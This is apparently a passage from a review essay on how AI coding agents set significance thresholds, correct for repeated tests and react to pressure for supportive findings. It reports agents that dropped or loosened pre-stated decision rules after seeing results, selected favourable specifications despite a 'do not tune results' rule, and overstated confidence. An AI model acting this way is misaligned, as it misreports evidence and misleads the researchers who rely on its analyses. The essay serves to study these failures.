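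That is probably mostly right, but the averages can't fully establish it because they give every estimate in a run the same weight, including dozens of robustness checks. If an agent changed only the one or two estimates it treated as its headline result, the average would barely change. The statistical models Claude Code chose did change under this prompt. The share using ordinary least squares, the simplest form of regression, fell from 60% to 22%, and the share with clustered standard errors fell from 36% to 19%. Clustering allows for the fact that people in the same country resemble each other. Leaving it out often makes p-values too small, although some of the models that replaced the simple regressions may have handled the problem in another way. Separating the two explanations would require knowing which estimates each run treated as its headline results and whether those had moved.

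### Whether missing rules explain the change

Alizadeh and colleagues think the verdicts flipped because Claude Code mostly left the decision rule out of the plan, rather than writing a softer one, and so was free to count mixed results as support. They point out that 12 of the 20 plans had no explicit rule under the selection prompt, up from 9 by default, and that at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in support.

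The other runs matter just as much. Subtracting the runs without a rule from the totals gives the verdicts of those that had one:

| Claude Code plans | Default: runs ending in support | Told to select: runs ending in support |
|---|---|---|
| With an explicit rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Without an explicit rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |
| All | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Among runs that kept a rule, the share that reported support rose from zero to at least 75%, so a missing rule can't explain the increase there.

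Omitted rules alone account for less than one of the 16 extra support verdicts. By default, 2 of the 9 plans without a rule led to support, and no plan with a rule did. If those rates had stayed the same while the number of plans without a rule rose from 9 to 12, there would have been about 2.7 support verdicts (12 × 2/9), but there were 18. Using the alternative count of 12 default plans with rules would not change this result much.

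By default, 10 of 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Under the selection prompt, only 2 did, although 8 plans contained one, so at least 6 runs stated a rule and then reached a verdict without citing it. The number of strict counting rules also fell from 6 to 2. Some of the remaining rules may have been easy to satisfy, and the agent may have ignored others. To tell which happened, we would need to know how many of the 8 rules the results met, and the published counts don't show that.

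Alizadeh and colleagues classify three runs as cases where the agent openly softened its standard, and in two of these it did so without changing alpha. In Run 10 of this condition, the plan's main specification called for a test of the combined index, which was not significant. The agent acknowledged that the conclusion was "sensitive to the choice of summary statistic" and then used a looser count that gave support.

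Once it had its results, the agent in run 6 replaced its 5% threshold with a rule it could see they would pass. It declared support because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, whether or not each was significant. This would be strong evidence if the estimates were independent, since with no effect, 16 or more would point that way only about 7 times in 10,000. But if every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5 and there were no effect, every count from 0 to 18 would be equally likely, so 16 or more would point that way in 3 cases out of 19, or about 16% of the time. Estimates built from the same respondents could easily be that closely correlated, so the rule's error rate was unknown.

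### Whether the agent did anything wrong

The user asked Claude Code for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, so one could object that it was following instructions when it selected such results and reported support. Alizadeh and colleagues partly accept this. They say the change may reflect instruction-following rather than deception, and they don't call it intentional manipulation.

On this view, the experiment measures obedience, and the default runs, which were cautious, better show what Claude Code does when nobody pressures it. The result also can't show that agents are worse than people, because nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction. A junior researcher whose professor asked for the most supportive analysis might well have complied too.

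However, the task's standing rules also included "Do not tune results" and required the agent to execute its plan exactly as written. The selection prompt appears to have been added to these rules, so the agent faced conflicting instructions and mostly followed the one that favoured the hypothesis. It could have followed both by picking out the most supportive results, labelling them as a selection, and answering the final question from the full set of estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 supportive conclusions included a disclosure of the selection, though that number matters more for judging the agent than the 18 itself.

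Real users are also unlikely to be this explicit. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and Gilardi (2026) found that subtle framing in a prompt could nudge agents toward searching for confirming specifications. Such framing is closer to what an eager researcher might type without thinking.

Codex received the same instruction and usually still reported a lack of support, so compliance wasn't inevitable. But the instruction may still have affected Codex. The number of runs with an either-or rule, which gives the hypothesis two chances to pass, rose from one to five. The share of its estimates that were positive and significant, and so contradicted the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choice of specifications at all. If anything, it seems to suggest the opposite,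 since someone looking for support would want fewer contrary results. The difference is small enough to be chance variation across 20 runs, but it isn't evidence that Codex ignored the request.

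## Whether the threshold changes with the field or the cost of error

Claude Code and Codex had no reason to use a threshold other than 0.05 in the immigration task, but many other tasks call for a stricter or looser one. A geneticist who scans the whole genome at 0.05 will get tens of thousands of false positives, while a company choosing between two button colours could reasonably use 0.20, because picking the wrong colour does almost no harm.

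Suppose a researcher asks a model to plan a drug trial and doesn't mention alpha. A good answer would consider how patients would be harmed if the researchers wrongly concluded that the drug works, or wrongly concluded that it doesn't. It would also consider how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial, how many comparisons the trial will make, and any threshold a regulator requires. The model might still settle on 0.05, but it should have a reason, and it should pick a different alpha for a much riskier drug. If the researcher leaves out something important, the model should ask about it or state what it assumed.

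### What different fields require

Particle physicists announce a discovery only when a result is five standard deviations, or five sigma, from what they would expect without the new particle. Chance alone produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries. Physicists search for excesses at many energies, so smaller ones are bound to turn up somewhere by chance. False discoveries in this field also do serious scientific and economic harm, as Naimi points out. Physicists use more cautious wording for weaker results. In mid-1990s papers on the top quark, they claimed only "evidence for" the particle at a p-value of roughly 0.005 and reserved "discovery" for about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

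Genome-wide association studies look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a disease or trait. Such a study amounts to about a million independent tests. If none of the variants were associated with the disease or trait, testing them all at 0.05 would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and use 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at about 5%.

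The US drug regulator has traditionally wanted two convincing trials before it approves a drug. In a single trial with a two-sided alpha of 0.05, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. The second trial also offers some protection against problems specific to the first, such as a badly run hospital.

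The conventions in psychology and economics have weaker justifications. Psychology's 0.05 comes from textbooks and journals, and nobody derived it from the costs of error. Economists often use 0.05 as well, but their tables commonly star any estimate with a p-value below 0.10. A reasonable defence of a looser threshold is that economists often can't collect more data, since there are only so many countries and recessions, and a strict threshold would make them miss many real effects. This doesn't explain why the threshold should be 0.10, though.

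Copying a strict threshold from another field would not make results as reliable as that field's. Naimi credits the success of genetics and particle physics mostly to the checks used alongside their thresholds. Geneticists check the quality of their genetic data, repeat their findings in other groups of people, and sometimes edit the gene to test its effect. Physicists spend years calibrating detectors and often hide the crucial data from themselves until they have settled the analysis.

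The planners of the tofacitinib trial, for which Naimi would have wanted a stricter alpha, calculated that 120 patients per group would give 90% power at an alpha of 0.05. The same power at 0.005 would have required about 190 per group. But the patients reported their own improvement, and side effects may have revealed to some of them that they were taking the real drug. If their expectations caused the improvement, a larger trial with a stricter alpha would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Naimi suggests comparing tofacitinib with the drugs these patients would otherwise have tried next, which carry similar risks. A good planner, human or model, would raise this issue before considering alpha.

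### The alpha that minimizes expected cost

In the simplest case, a one-sided z-test, the analyst divides the estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-score, and declares an effect if the score is above a cutoff. When there is no effect, z-scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A real effect raises the mean to a higher number, d, but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. In the tutoring study, where the standard error was 1 point, a true gain of 2.8 points would give d = 2.8. The standard error shrinks as a study gets larger, so d grows with the square root of the sample size.

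The best cutoff also depends on k, which combines the cost of each error with the chance that the analyst is in a position to make it:

k = (chance of no effect × cost of a false positive) / (chance of a real effect × cost of a false negative).

Raising the cutoff slightly prevents some false positives and causes some false negatives. This is worth doing until the expected savings no longer exceed the expected losses. At any given z, the bell curve for a real effect is exp(dz − d²/2) times as high as the curve for no effect, and the savings and losses balance where that ratio equals k. Taking logarithms and solving for z gives

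z = d/2 + ln(k)/d.

The best alpha is the share of the no-effect curve above this cutoff:

| k | Best cutoff at d = 2.5 | Best alpha at d = 2.5 | Power at d = 2.5 | Best alpha at d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 99% | 0.077 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.023 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 0.015 | 63% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 0.001 | 28% | 0.0008 |

At d = 2.5, an alpha of 0.05 is best only if k is about 2.7. At d = 4, which is the same effect in a study about 2.6 times as large, it is best only if k is about 0.24. Suppose the effect is as likely to be real as not. A researcher who uses 0.05 in both studies is then acting as if a false positive were 2.7 times as bad as a false negative in the small study, and only a quarter as bad in the large one. Nothing about the consequences has changed except the number of participants. If k really is 2.7, the larger study should use about 0.012. (The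 usual two-sided 0.05 puts only 0.025 in the direction of interest, so the corresponding values of k are about 5.9 and 0.85, but the problem is the same.)

The best alpha depends as much on how likely the effect is to be real as on how bad each error is. If only one tutoring programme in ten works, and a false positive is as bad as a missed effect, then k is 9 and the district's best one-sided alpha is about 0.014.

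People who disagree about thresholds mostly accept this reasoning. The 72 researchers who proposed a default of 0.005 wrote that the choice should depend on the prior odds, the number of hypotheses and the relative cost of the errors, among other things. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane and colleagues quote that passage to argue against the proposal, because the right trade-off varies enormously across studies and a single default can't suit them all. They also doubt that a choice between two options with fixed costs describes how scientists learn. Naimi worries that the weights in such calculations are often unconnected to real scientific stakes.

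Those are good reasons not to take the third decimal place of alpha seriously. The formula also assumes a particular size for the effect, if the effect is real, and planners rarely know that size. But it shows whether alpha should rise or fall, and roughly by how much, when the consequences of an error change by a factor of ten.

### Whether the analyst should weigh the costs at all

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. On this view, a model that sets a significance threshold of 0.05 has made a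 value judgment, even if its output doesn't mention one.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. The same finding may inform many decisions with very different stakes, so there is no single answer to how serious an error would be. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

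Jeffrey's proposal suits cases where a language model has no information about how its user will use a result. The model could report the estimate, the uncertainty and a probability, and leave the threshold to someone who knows the stakes. The proposal helps less in planning a study, because someone has to choose a sample size, and that choice already trades the risk of missing an effect against the cost of more participants.

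Adjusting the threshold to the cost of error also requires reasonably accurate probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models results from published biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, well above chance. But their stated probabilities were systematically too low, and by a standard accuracy score they did no better than always answering 50%. Training a smaller open model to state accurate probabilities fixed most of the problem.

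Jeffrey's division of labour also fails if the stakes affect the probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues asked six small open models for the probability of an event, then asked again after adding the costs of acting wrongly. The evidence was the same, so the probability should not have changed, but when the models answered without reasoning first, it moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. A user who applied their own costs to the second probability would count the stakes twice.

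### Existing tests usually supply the threshold

No published experiment appears to have varied a study's field or stakes and recorded which alpha a language model chose. Many studies examine models that help plan research, but they measure other things.

Power calculations are the most common subject. Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, gave two versions of ChatGPT 24 problems from a textbook and a teaching website. The newer version, ChatGPT-4o, missed the reference sample size by about 3% on average. Its wrong answers were more often too low than too high, which would leave a study with slightly less power than planned. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) describes a similar task built from 2,143 real trials, in which the model receives the alpha, power, expected effect and dropout rate,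 and returns the number of participants. Both tasks test arithmetic and choosing the right formula, so a model could get every answer right without knowing why anyone would want an alpha other than 0.05.

In *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 36 researchers to plan eight studies with either PowerGPT, a chatbot connected to statistical software, or conventional tools. Of the sample sizes that participants completed, 94% were correct with PowerGPT and 55% without it. Each problem fixed the target power, and three statisticians had agreed on a single correct answer. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it doesn't let participants apply a different standard when they think a particular study needs one.

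Studies of whole trial protocols have had other aims. *Large Language Models in Randomized Controlled Trials Design* (Jin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether GPT-4 could help design trials with broader eligibility and more diverse recruitment. *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) used GPT-4o to review the statistical plans of trials for 15 treatments against guidance from the US regulator. A plan can comply with guidance and still use the same alpha regardless of how dangerous the treatment is.

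In A/B tests, where companies show different versions of a product to different users, engineers rather than the model may choose the threshold. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that picks which procedures to run and in what order, while ordinary code computes every number it reports, which prevents arithmetic mistakes. Engineers could also fix the threshold in the code of such a system, and the agent's reports would then not be evidence of how the model itself would choose one.

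The evidence on field conventions also doesn't show whether models choose the threshold themselves. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (2026) reports that an agent ran a genome-wide study of high blood pressure and found the same main genetic signals as an expert analysis, all of which passed the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. The agent may have known the threshold, but the experts or the standard software could equally have supplied it. Igoe and colleagues put the criterion for a true hypothesis into the question, so their models didn't have to choose one.

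In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code carry out complete particle-physics analyses. They gave it written conventions on matters such as software, plotting and specialized techniques, arguing that general models "cannot reliably guess" conventions that vary so much by field. That may be right, but they didn't test it. A model could also easily know the five-sigma discovery threshold without knowing a physics collaboration's plotting rules, because the threshold is far more famous.

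### Models that are told what each error costs

The closest evidence on stakes comes from medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 1,248 patient descriptions to 18 model configurations (six models, each at three levels of reasoning). They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate session, whether to send the patient to the emergency department. Some versions of the second question stated how serious a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1.

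Decision theory gives a definite answer here. The model should refer the patient whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, this rule means referring anyone whose probability of having an emergency is above 1 in 11. The z-test formula follows the same rule, so with the same ratio of harms, the probability that the effect is real is 1 in 11 at the best cutoff. To choose alpha, a planner also needs the prior probability and d.

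The researchers inferred the cost ratio each model seemed to be using by comparing its decisions with its own probabilities. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, which were smaller or less capable, did so when they could reason first but barely responded to the ratios without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios.

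So capable models can adjust a decision threshold when told the costs, which makes it harder to argue that a model uses 0.05 everywhere because it can't reason about costs. When no costs were stated, the recovered ratios varied a lot between models, and even between reasoning levels of the same model. In the decision question about Drug A and Drug B, by contrast, several models switched at exactly 0.05. A plausible explanation for the difference is that triage has no well-known threshold to use by default, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm it.

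Weaker models do much worse. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four older open models to classify 768 patients' risk of diabetes as high or low, and varied the cost ratio and its wording. A model should answer "high" more often when the cost of a missed case rises, and "low" more often when the cost of a false alarm rises. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed both this test and a check that the responses came in the right order. More often, a bigger number in the prompt shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it described. An experimenter who raised only the cost of missed cases could have mistaken this for good judgment.

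The six small models in the coherent-decisions experiment had similar trouble. When they answered without reasoning first, they chose an action that contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases. In another test, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length in half of the cases and left the other half complete. When the models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of all cases. Reasoning helped the larger models, and after training on such cases, five of the six were right at least 93% of the time. This matters for study planning because researchers hardly ever state the cost of a false positive, and a model that doesn't detect the omission will use a default. Nobody has yet shown whether the strongest current models detect it when they plan a study.

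### An experiment that could answer the question

The missing experiment would prompt a model for a complete analysis plan without mentioning alpha, significance or 95% intervals. Each prompt would fix the sample size and expected effect so that d = 2.5, and would state that about half of similar treatments work. With these fixed, k is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. The prompt would also specify a yes-or-no decision based on a one-sided test, and would state that no regulator or journal requires a particular threshold, because otherwise a model that wrote 0.05 could simply be following the rules.

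Some prompts would leave out the stakes. Others would give only facts that suggest them, such as that a drug is cheap and familiar or that it is new and may cause cancer. The rest would state how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. These ratios should include cases where the false positive is worse and cases where the false negative is worse, because Liu and colleagues found that the best alpha is 0.37 when a false positive is a tenth as bad as a false negative and 0.015 when it is ten times as bad.

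The main measure would be the alpha in the plan, which the experimenter can convert into the cost ratio it implies using ln(k) = dz − d²/2. The experimenter can then plot the implied ratio against the stated one, both on logarithmic scales, and measure the slope. The slope is 0 if the model always writes 0.05 and 1 if it adjusts alpha fully to the costs. A model that moved only from 0.21 to 0.044 between those two conditions would have a slope of about 0.5. The experimenter should also record whether the model asked about missing costs or followed Jeffrey and left the decision to the user, without counting either as a failure.

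A test of field conventions would present the same study as a particle search, a genome-wide scan, a psychology experiment, an economic analysis or a drug trial, with the details each field needs. A model might write 0.05 into a genome-wide plan because it has never learned the field's stricter threshold, or because it knows the threshold and doesn't apply it. To find out which, researchers can ask the model in separate runs for the threshold the field uses, for a plan with no hint, and for a plan that follows the field's usual standards. The runs have to be separate because a question about the threshold would remind the model to use it.

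| States the convention when asked | Uses it with no hint | Uses it after the hint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The model doesn't know the convention |
| Yes | No | Yes | It knows the convention but needs a reminder |
| Yes | No | No | It can recite the convention but not apply it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It applies the convention unprompted |

A model could still give the threshold in the last row by associating the word "genome" with 5 × 10⁻⁸. An experimenter could check for this by changing the number of tests. A scan equivalent to five million independent tests requires a threshold of 1 × 10⁻⁸, while a follow-up study of one variant identified in an earlier scan could reasonably use 0.05. A model that understands the reason for the convention would give different thresholds for the two.

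Costs need a similar check, although they have no conventional threshold for the model to recall. In separate runs, the model would have to say which error is worse in each scenario and what alpha follows from given values of d and k. If it answers both correctly but still writes 0.05 into every plan, it can compare the errors and calculate alpha but isn't using those abilities to choose a threshold.

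Trial statisticians should get the same prompts. The people who planned the aspirin and tofacitinib trials used 0.05 for both, so a human slope near zero wouldn't be surprising. The experimenter should also write many scenarios for each condition and run each a few times, rather than repeat one wording hundreds of times.

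## How many analyses lie behind a reported p-value

A coding agent can run dozens of tests in a few minutes and report only one of them. This can produce far more false positives than intended, even if the planner weighed both types of error and chose a sensible alpha.

### What repeated testing does to 0.05

Suppose tutoring does nothing, and the district compares the two groups of pupils on 14 outcomes, such as reading, attendance and homework. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 14 find nothing is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so the chance of at least one false positive is 51%. For k tests,

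chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.0036 |
| 25 | 72% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0005 |

The last column shows the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests and comparing it with 0.05 is equivalent. Geneticists use this correction when they divide 0.05 by a million. It works even if the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances, and 14 chances of 0.05/14 add up to 0.05.

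The stricter threshold reduces power. If tutoring really raised one of the 14 outcomes by 2.8 standard errors, the district would detect it 80% of the time at 0.05 but only about 45% of the time at 0.0036. Holm's correction is a little less strict. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/14, the next lowest with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Both corrections require knowing how many tests were run, which a reader can't tell from a single p-value. Agents could easily log every test, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds that typical pipelines compute p-values automatically and keep no record of the comparisons they discard.

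### An agent that counted its tests only when asked

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. He had simulated all five demographic and six behavioural variables as random noise. Claude Code searched the correlations and group comparisons and, without correcting for multiple comparisons, reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019).

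Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust, given the number of comparisons. Claude Code counted about 25 tests, multiplied 0.019 by 25 to get 0.475, and withdrew the finding. This was correct, because the lowest of 25 independent p-values will be 0.019 or less 38% of the time when there are no real effects. The count of 25 is doubtful, though, because eleven variables form 55 pairs. A higher count wouldn't have changed the conclusion here, but it could if the corrected p-value were nearer the threshold.

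A new session with the same data produced a different finding. Women reported 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8, with a p-value of 0.0001. That p-value would survive a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests, or for 55. The result might have been extraordinary luck, or the agent might have used a test that didn't suit the data, in which case correcting for the number of tests wouldn't fix the p-value. The agent also can't have run the same tests in both sessions, since in the earlier one it called 0.019 its strongest significant result.

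This is an anecdote about two sessions, and Kucharski asked for patterns rather than a test of a hypothesis. It shows that Claude Code could do the correction but didn't do it unprompted. It doesn't show how often that happens.

### Stating the rule in advance

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave each agent 700 months of simulated investment returns, eight possible predictors, and up to 40 calls to run code or try models. The agent then had to conclude whether its forecast would beat the historical average. In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors was related to returns.

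Four agents still expected to beat the average in 16% to 44% of those 110 samples. A conventional test of nine candidate predictors with Holm's correction gave a false positive in 8%, which exceeded 5% partly because these samples contained, by chance, unusually many misleading predictors. In the 80 null samples from the main design, an analyst who tested each of the eight predictors at 0.05 without correction would have had at least one false positive in 51%. The agents' rates in the same samples were 16% to 42%, so they were more careful than that analyst but much less careful than one who used the correction.

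The agents hadn't broken any rule, because the instructions let them decide how much evidence to require. Liu then added a sentence telling three of the agents to predict success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account every specification they had tried. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each agent predicted success.

| Agent | No predictor: without rule → with rule | Weak real predictor: without rule → with rule |
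|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 → 3 | 74 → 45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 → 0 | 59 → 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41 → 1 | 71 → 15 |

False positives almost disappeared, but the two GPT models also lost most of their real discoveries. A stricter standard inevitably misses some real predictors, but these models missed more than necessary. A Holm-corrected test strict enough to give 1% false positives would still have detected about 25% of the real predictors. Opus 5.5 kept more of its discoveries and did about as well as a conventional test with the same false-positive rate.

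The added sentence both names a threshold and tells the agent to count its specifications, so the experiment can't show which part mattered. It does show that the agents' usual standard is easy to change. A user who wants a 5% threshold should say so, though the agent may then apply a much stricter one.

### Two errors on shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) looked at how agents go wrong when there is no real effect to find. They gave GPT-5.2-Codex eleven published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0, a strong no, to 100, a strong yes. It analyzed each dataset 100 times with the original data and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column separately, which destroys any real association. The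 runs also varied in details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as column names.

A "yes" required an average score on the real data significantly above 50 and an overlap of less than 0.2 between the scores on real and shuffled data, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions. Six of the eleven datasets failed at least one of these two checks.

Six in eleven is not an error rate, because in five of the six datasets the agent's average score on the real data was well below 50. It usually answered no for those five, which may well be correct. Only the dataset on class size and school performance produced an average "yes" (55.8) that overlapped too much with the scores on noise (0.28). An ordinary user runs an agent once, so it is more worrying that every dataset had at least one run that answered yes.

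Average scores on the shuffled data were between 7 and 32, so the agent mostly recognized noise. Rewolinski and colleagues read the runs where it didn't and traced the vast majority of these failures to two errors.

In some runs the agent misread significance. For one shuffled dataset, the question was whether having children makes extramarital affairs less common. Affairs were about equally common among people without children (25.7%) and people with children (24.7%), and the two p-values were 0.78 and 0.87. The agent still concluded that children were associated with fewer affairs and gave a score of 80. It seems to have treated high p-values as strong evidence.

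In other runs the agent tried several tests and based its answer on the lowest p-value. In one, it used data on children at eight sites to test whether copying the majority varies with culture and age. It found no significant effect of age, but some sites differed from the reference site, with a lowest p-value of about 0.006, and it answered 70. The agent had run two regressions, each with one age term and seven site comparisons, for a total of 16 tests. Multiplying the lowest p-value by 16 to correct for this gives about 0.096. The agent also reported that several sites were significant, but this is weaker support than it looks because every comparison used the same reference site. If that site was unusual by chance, several comparisons could have been significant together.

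Neither error came from ignorance of the standard. The prompt told the agent that relationships without consistent statistical significance should get a "no".

The agent's stated confidence did not identify the fragile conclusions either. The researchers had a separate session of the same model review each analysis and estimate how many of 100 slightly different reanalyses would give a higher score. The rank correlation between this estimate and the share of other runs that did score higher was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where 1 is a perfect match in order and 0 is no relation. Liu also found that the three commercial agents were overconfident. When they predicted that their forecasts would beat the average, they put the chance at 59% to 69%, but the forecasts beat it only 35% to 48% of the time.

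### Opposite beliefs and a hundred models

An analyst who prefers one answer may keep running analyses until one produces it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a stated belief is enough to make an agent do this. One of their four questions was the immigration question that Alizadeh and colleagues used. Twenty Claude Code agents received a paragraph describing a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and thinks immigration undermines support for welfare. Another twenty received a paragraph describing a scientist with the opposite views. All were told to analyze the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result.

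Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds. It then had to choose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The gap was 2.8 points among 42 human teams with opposing views, according to the data behind Borjas and Breznau's disputed finding. Agents with opposing beliefs about coffee, social media and gut bacteria also reached different conclusions.

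The gap was much larger in z-scores, at 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. The cutoffs for significance at 0.05 are −1.96 and 1.96, only 3.92 apart, so at least one group of agents must have had an average z-score beyond one of them.

Selection alone can produce a gap of this size. If an agent fits 100 independent models to data with no effect and picks the highest z-score, it will get about 2.5 on average. An agent that picks the lowest will get about −2.5, a gap of 5. In practice, models of the same data are far from independent, so chance alone would produce a smaller gap, but the immigration data also contain real differences between measures and countries that an agent can exploit.

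Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years to remove any real association. The two groups still differed by 0.8 points. That difference must have come entirely from which models the agents tried and which they reported.

In the logs, the gap was close to zero after one round, grew as the agents revised their models, and grew again when they chose the one to report. Models that measured immigration as a stock tended to give negative results, while models that used flows tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. When both kinds of agent saw nearly the same negative estimates, the anti-immigration agent took them as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted them and planned to adjust for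 this. The bias lay in looking for a problem only when the result was unwelcome, since many economists would approve of the adjustment itself, and across all the agents' models it made positive results less likely.

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%), and the gaps above come from those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). They saw a detailed summary of the chosen model but not the other 99 models, so they could only judge whether it was defensible on its own.

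The human check is only weak evidence that the AI reviewer was reliable, though. Its verdict matched the human majority in 28 of 40 cases (70%), but two reviewers who passed analyses at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time. The high pass rates make it plausible that most of the analyses were sound, but they don't show that the AI reviewer recognized the unsound ones.

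### Why another stated belief changed so little

In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, a stated anti-immigration belief hardly moved either agent's average estimate. The data and the number of runs per condition were similar, but much else was different:

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One belief against no stated belief | Two opposite beliefs |
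| Reminders of the belief | None | At the start of every round |
| When the agent saw results | After it had fixed its plan | After each of ten rounds |
| Estimate compared | Average of every model in the run | The one model the agent chose |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 in a repeat |

Some of the discrepancy comes from how the estimates are compared and averaged. If two opposite beliefs shift estimates equally in opposite directions, comparing either one with no belief shows only half the gap between them. Averaging every model in a run also hides any bias in which model the agent emphasizes.

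The task probably explains most of the rest. Miao and colleagues' agents each had the same beliefs in round one as in round ten, but the agents hardly differed at the start. Their beliefs began to matter once they could respond to results, and mattered more when they had to pick a single model. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to follow a plan fixed in advance, which left them far less room to respond to results or choose between models.

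The models could also have differed in how easily a belief swayed them, and neither team ran both tasks on the same model. But Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found only a modest effect of belief in even older models. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, telling some agents to assume the hypothesis was true and others to suspect it was false. The share that declared the hypothesis supported differed only modestly between these groups, and in two of the datasets their p-values were almost indistinguishable from those of neutral agents. These agents could revise their work after seeing results, but nobody made them fit 100 models or reminded them of their belief every round.

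Instructions to search for support had a much larger effect. The share of supportive verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most insistent instructions, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs, including more than half of those with instructions to find support. Excluding the rejected runs reduced the differences but didn't remove them.

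Rewolinski and colleagues tested five kinds of change that shouldn't matter, including strong statements that the answer was yes or that it was no. Together, the five kinds explained less than 6% of the variance in scores on any dataset. A share that small would still allow the scores after the two opposite statements to differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

A single sentence did have a large effect in Liu's experiment. GPT-6.1 Sol predicted success in 19% of samples after being told that timing the market was very unlikely to work, in 38% with no such sentence, and in 59% after being told that prior research indicated a genuine signal. The other two agents' predictions shifted in the same direction. This isn't necessarily a bias. A claim about earlier research is evidence if the agent has reason to trust it, and a good analyst should be readier to accept a weak result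 that fits what others have found. A preference for tougher immigration laws is no reason to accept a weak result, so Liu's finding doesn't conflict with the small effects of belief in other studies.

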